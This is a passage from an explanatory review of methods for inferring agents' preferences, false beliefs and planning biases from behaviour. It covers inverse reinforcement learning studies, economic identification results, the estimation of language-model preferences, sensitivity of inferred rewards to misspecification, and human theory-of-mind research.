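An "open" sign distinguishes a false belief from dislike and from a lapse. Each time the person goes in after seeing the sign, the odds of a false belief against either alternative rise by a factor of about 1.6. The person's choice the night before distinguishes dislike from a lapse, because the queue and the breakfast are both in the future then and the person gives them the same reduced weight.

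*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a similar reversal with money. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they sometimes take the $100 immediately.

These tests also rest on assumptions. Calling the morning choice a lapse assumes that the evening choice shows what the person really wants. But the record of both choices also fits the view that the person flatters themselves in the evening and shows their true taste in the morning.

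*MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can infer mental states, contains a similar case. A person who is searching for something passes a container and doesn't go back to check it. They may think the object they want isn't there, or they may want an object that wouldn't be there. Each question states either the goal or the belief, and the model must infer the other, which is much easier than inferring it from behaviour alone.

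### Learning what an agent believes

Some mistakes come from false beliefs about what actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer these beliefs from earlier tasks and then use them to interpret new ones:

1. Watch the person perform several tasks whose rewards the observer knows.
2. Find one set of believed transitions that, through the soft Bellman equations, makes the person's actions on all these tasks as probable as possible.
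3. On a new task, infer the reward by maximum-entropy IRL, using the believed transitions in place of the real ones.

Suppose a person in a corridor believes that the left button moves them right. If an observer knows that they are trying to reach the right-hand end, pressing "left" is evidence of this belief. But the person might instead believe that every button leads to the right-hand end, so the observer needs to see more than one task. If the person presses "right" when asked to reach the left-hand end, that rules out the second explanation.

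In a simulated grid world, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from a user with false beliefs, while IRL that used a learned model of those beliefs recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as tasks with known goals. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program translated each action into one with the effect the player seemed to expect, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

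The human experiment tested assistance, and nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly. The belief models were also small, with at most seven adjustable parameters in the continuous tasks. The method assumes that a person acts almost optimally given their beliefs and that those beliefs don't change. Its most important assumption is that the observer knows the rewards of the earlier tasks. Old recordings meet this assumption only if someone also recorded what the person was trying to do.

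### Learning biases across many tasks

Shah and colleagues try to learn the whole planner. They train a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Once the network imitates a person's planning, the observer can adjust the reward for a new map until its policy matches what the person did.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, so behaviour across tasks can reveal regularities in planning. But the same behaviour also fits a planner that seeks the lowest reward, if the sign of every reward is flipped. They therefore also make one of two other assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, it knows none of the rewards. It first trains a network to model the planning of simulated optimal agents, so that the search starts near rational planning, and then adjusts the planner and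 rewards together.

They tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. The table shows what percentage of the maximum true reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards. The "impulsive" demonstrator doesn't foresee that it will give in to a small nearby reward.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal planning | Network assumes the exponential rule | Network learns planning, 7,000 known rewards | Network learns planning, no known rewards | Exact planner for an optimal agent |
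|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Impulsive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Follows the exponential rule | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Impulsive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the demonstrator's planner was safer than assuming the wrong one. But the network plans only approximately, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this approximation outweighs the gain from learning the biases. Results with an exact planner supported that conclusion for demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner failed badly with some noisy ones.

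In the version without known rewards, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent when the researchers left out the initial training on optimal agents. The other data were the same, so thousands of recorded tasks could not replace the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly rational.

A bias that the observer understands can even help the observer infer a person's goals. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whatever its reward, but an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger of two prizes, which reveals their preference.

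### Estimating preferences and beliefs together

Economists have worked out when choices can reveal both preferences and beliefs. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) starts with options whose outcomes are certain. Choices among these reveal the person's preferences, and choices among options whose outcomes depend on uncertain facts then reveal the distribution of the person's beliefs.

In the café case, the observer could offer the person a choice between two breakfasts already on the table, so that it doesn't matter whether the café is open. Suppose a series of such choices shows that going in would be worth 1 if the café were open, and the observer knows that a wasted trip costs 0.5. A 45 per cent chance of going in then implies that the person thinks the café is open with probability 0.2. This works only if the person weighs the breakfast the same way in both settings. If they like the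 café but give up at the sight of a queue, the observer will mistake this lapse for doubt that the café is open.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who pay a cost in attention to learn about their options before choosing. If there are no hidden differences between people, an observer can recover the value of one option and the cost of attention, but only some features of the other option's value, even when people's initial beliefs are wrong and unknown. An observer who knows both values and the cost can also recover the beliefs. These results require observable circumstances that affect each value and the cost separately, and they assume that people choose how much to learn in a particular rational way. More records of the same choice would not provide that variation or justify that assumption.

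*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates agents' preferences together with several kinds of mistake. The agents are language models that play three games with a scripted partner. In one game, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the pair. A low contribution could mean that the agent cares little about its partner, ignores later rounds or gives them little weight.

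The model of the agent's choices is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a | s) + ωp_one(a | s)] + ε/|A|.

Here p_full is the exponential rule for an agent that plans to the end of the game, and p_one is the same rule for an agent that looks only one round ahead. The number ω is the share of short-sighted choices, ε is the share of random ones, and |A| is the number of actions. Both rules also include a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and p_full can discount later rounds. The observer infers these numbers together with the agent's weights on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment.

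Abels and colleagues used 500 varied scenarios per game, each with one to five rounds. Varying the number of rounds helps separate short-sightedness from other explanations for a low contribution, since short-sightedness can't explain one in a one-round game. They also told the agent the partner's rule, so the observer didn't have to infer what the agent believed about its partner. The formula rules out an anti-rational agent by requiring higher-valued actions to be at least as probable as lower-valued ones, apart from the effect of repetition. The scenarios provide evidence about planning, but the researchers chose this requirement and the list of things an agent might value.

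A language model's inferred preferences are hard to check because its developers may not know what goals training has produced. Abels and colleagues gave three models written personas with 24 different sets of priorities. The recovered weights broadly matched these instructions, though results differed between models and games. A model of choice fitted in one game helped predict behaviour in the others, but preferences from standard economic questionnaires did not do so consistently. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) recovers a probability distribution over a model's possible rewards instead of a single reward. It measures how the distribution narrows as evidence arrives, then tests the inferred reward by using it to fine-tune a language model. The distribution shows the remaining ambiguity only among the rewards the auditor has allowed for, and only under the assumed link between rewards and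 behaviour. If that link is wrong, the distribution could narrow around the wrong goal.

### When the assumed link is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in the assumed link between an agent's reward and its behavior can make the inferred reward very wrong. They measure the error in the reward with a STARC distance, which ignores scale and harmless shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and the maximum is 1.

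If the observer assumes the wrong noise level in the agent's choices, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate first examined such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Errors in the agent's action probabilities are more serious. Suppose one agent values red at 0.01 and green at 0, and another has the opposite preference. They take red 50.25 and 49.75 per cent of the time, respectively, so a tiny error could make the observer infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous mapping from rewards to policies, including the exponential rule, has this problem for some rewards. An observer who knows that the agent has strong preferences can rule out this example.

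Any error in the discount or the transitions, however small, also removes any guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5. Suppose the agent from the previous section, who chooses "go" in state A 80 per cent of the time, has a discount of 0.9 and rewards of 899.8 for going, −1.6 for staying and −1,000.7 for either action in B. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.89 could infer a reward of 889.8 for going and get everything else right. But an agent with the inferred rewards and the true discount would go less than once in a thousand times.

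The example needs large rewards that almost cancel, and the theorem covers every reward that fits the agent's behavior, including ones a sensible program would never select. An observer that reports log π(a | s) makes no error here, because that formula doesn't contain the discount. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Past experience could help choose the restriction. Practice in the environment gives the observer better estimates of the real transitions, but it doesn't reveal what the agent believes about them.

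### How people infer goals

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone.

Bayesian inverse planning is an attempt to describe the assumptions people make when they infer an agent's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of an agent moving through simple mazes towards one of several marked places, and asked how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the answers with models that use Bayes' rule to infer the goal, given a prior over goals and the assumption that the agent plans approximately rationally. Across three experiments, these models predicted people's judgements well. The best prior depended on the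 task. For example, people seemed to allow for an agent changing its goal on the way.

Later models also infer beliefs. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the observer gives a prior weight to every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, then multiplies each weight by the probability of each action it sees, given that combination. In the café case, what the observer infers about someone's preferences depends on what it assumes about people's beliefs. Say it thinks the person is equally likely to like or dislike the café. A person who likes it and thinks it is open walks past 10 per cent of the time, and everyone else does so 90 per cent of the time. If the observer assumes that half of all people think the café is shut, seeing someone walk past leaves a 36 per cent chance that they like it. If it assumes that only a tenth think so, the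 chance is 17 per cent.

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested whether people infer something about the world from another's choices or just copy them. They first taught 43 participants the food preferences of two agents, one with tastes like the participant's and one with different tastes. During brain scans, the participants watched each agent choose between slot machines that dispensed food, and sometimes had to choose a machine themselves. They never saw which food came out.

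Participants picked the best machine for their own tastes about equally often after watching either agent. A model that inferred each machine's food probabilities explained their choices better than an imitation model did, even one that could reverse the choices of an agent with different tastes. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, tracked how much the agent, rather than the participant, valued the expected food.

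In this experiment, Collette and colleagues reversed the usual problem by telling participants what the agents wanted and asking them to infer what the machines gave. Participants therefore didn't have to distinguish a strange preference from a mistake, and neither did those in the maze experiments. Both support the idea that people treat others as roughly rational, but neither shows where this assumption comes from or whether it is right. People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

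Research on children suggests that experience plays a part. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) report in their review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, that children begin to understand false beliefs at three or four, and do so reliably at five or six. In the classic test, Anne moves Sally's toy while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children whose parents often talk about mental states develop such abilities earlier. These conversations may play the same role for children as known rewards do in Reddy's and Shah's methods, because a parent who explains that Sally wants her toy and thinks it is still in the box supplies the goal and the belief along with the behaviour.
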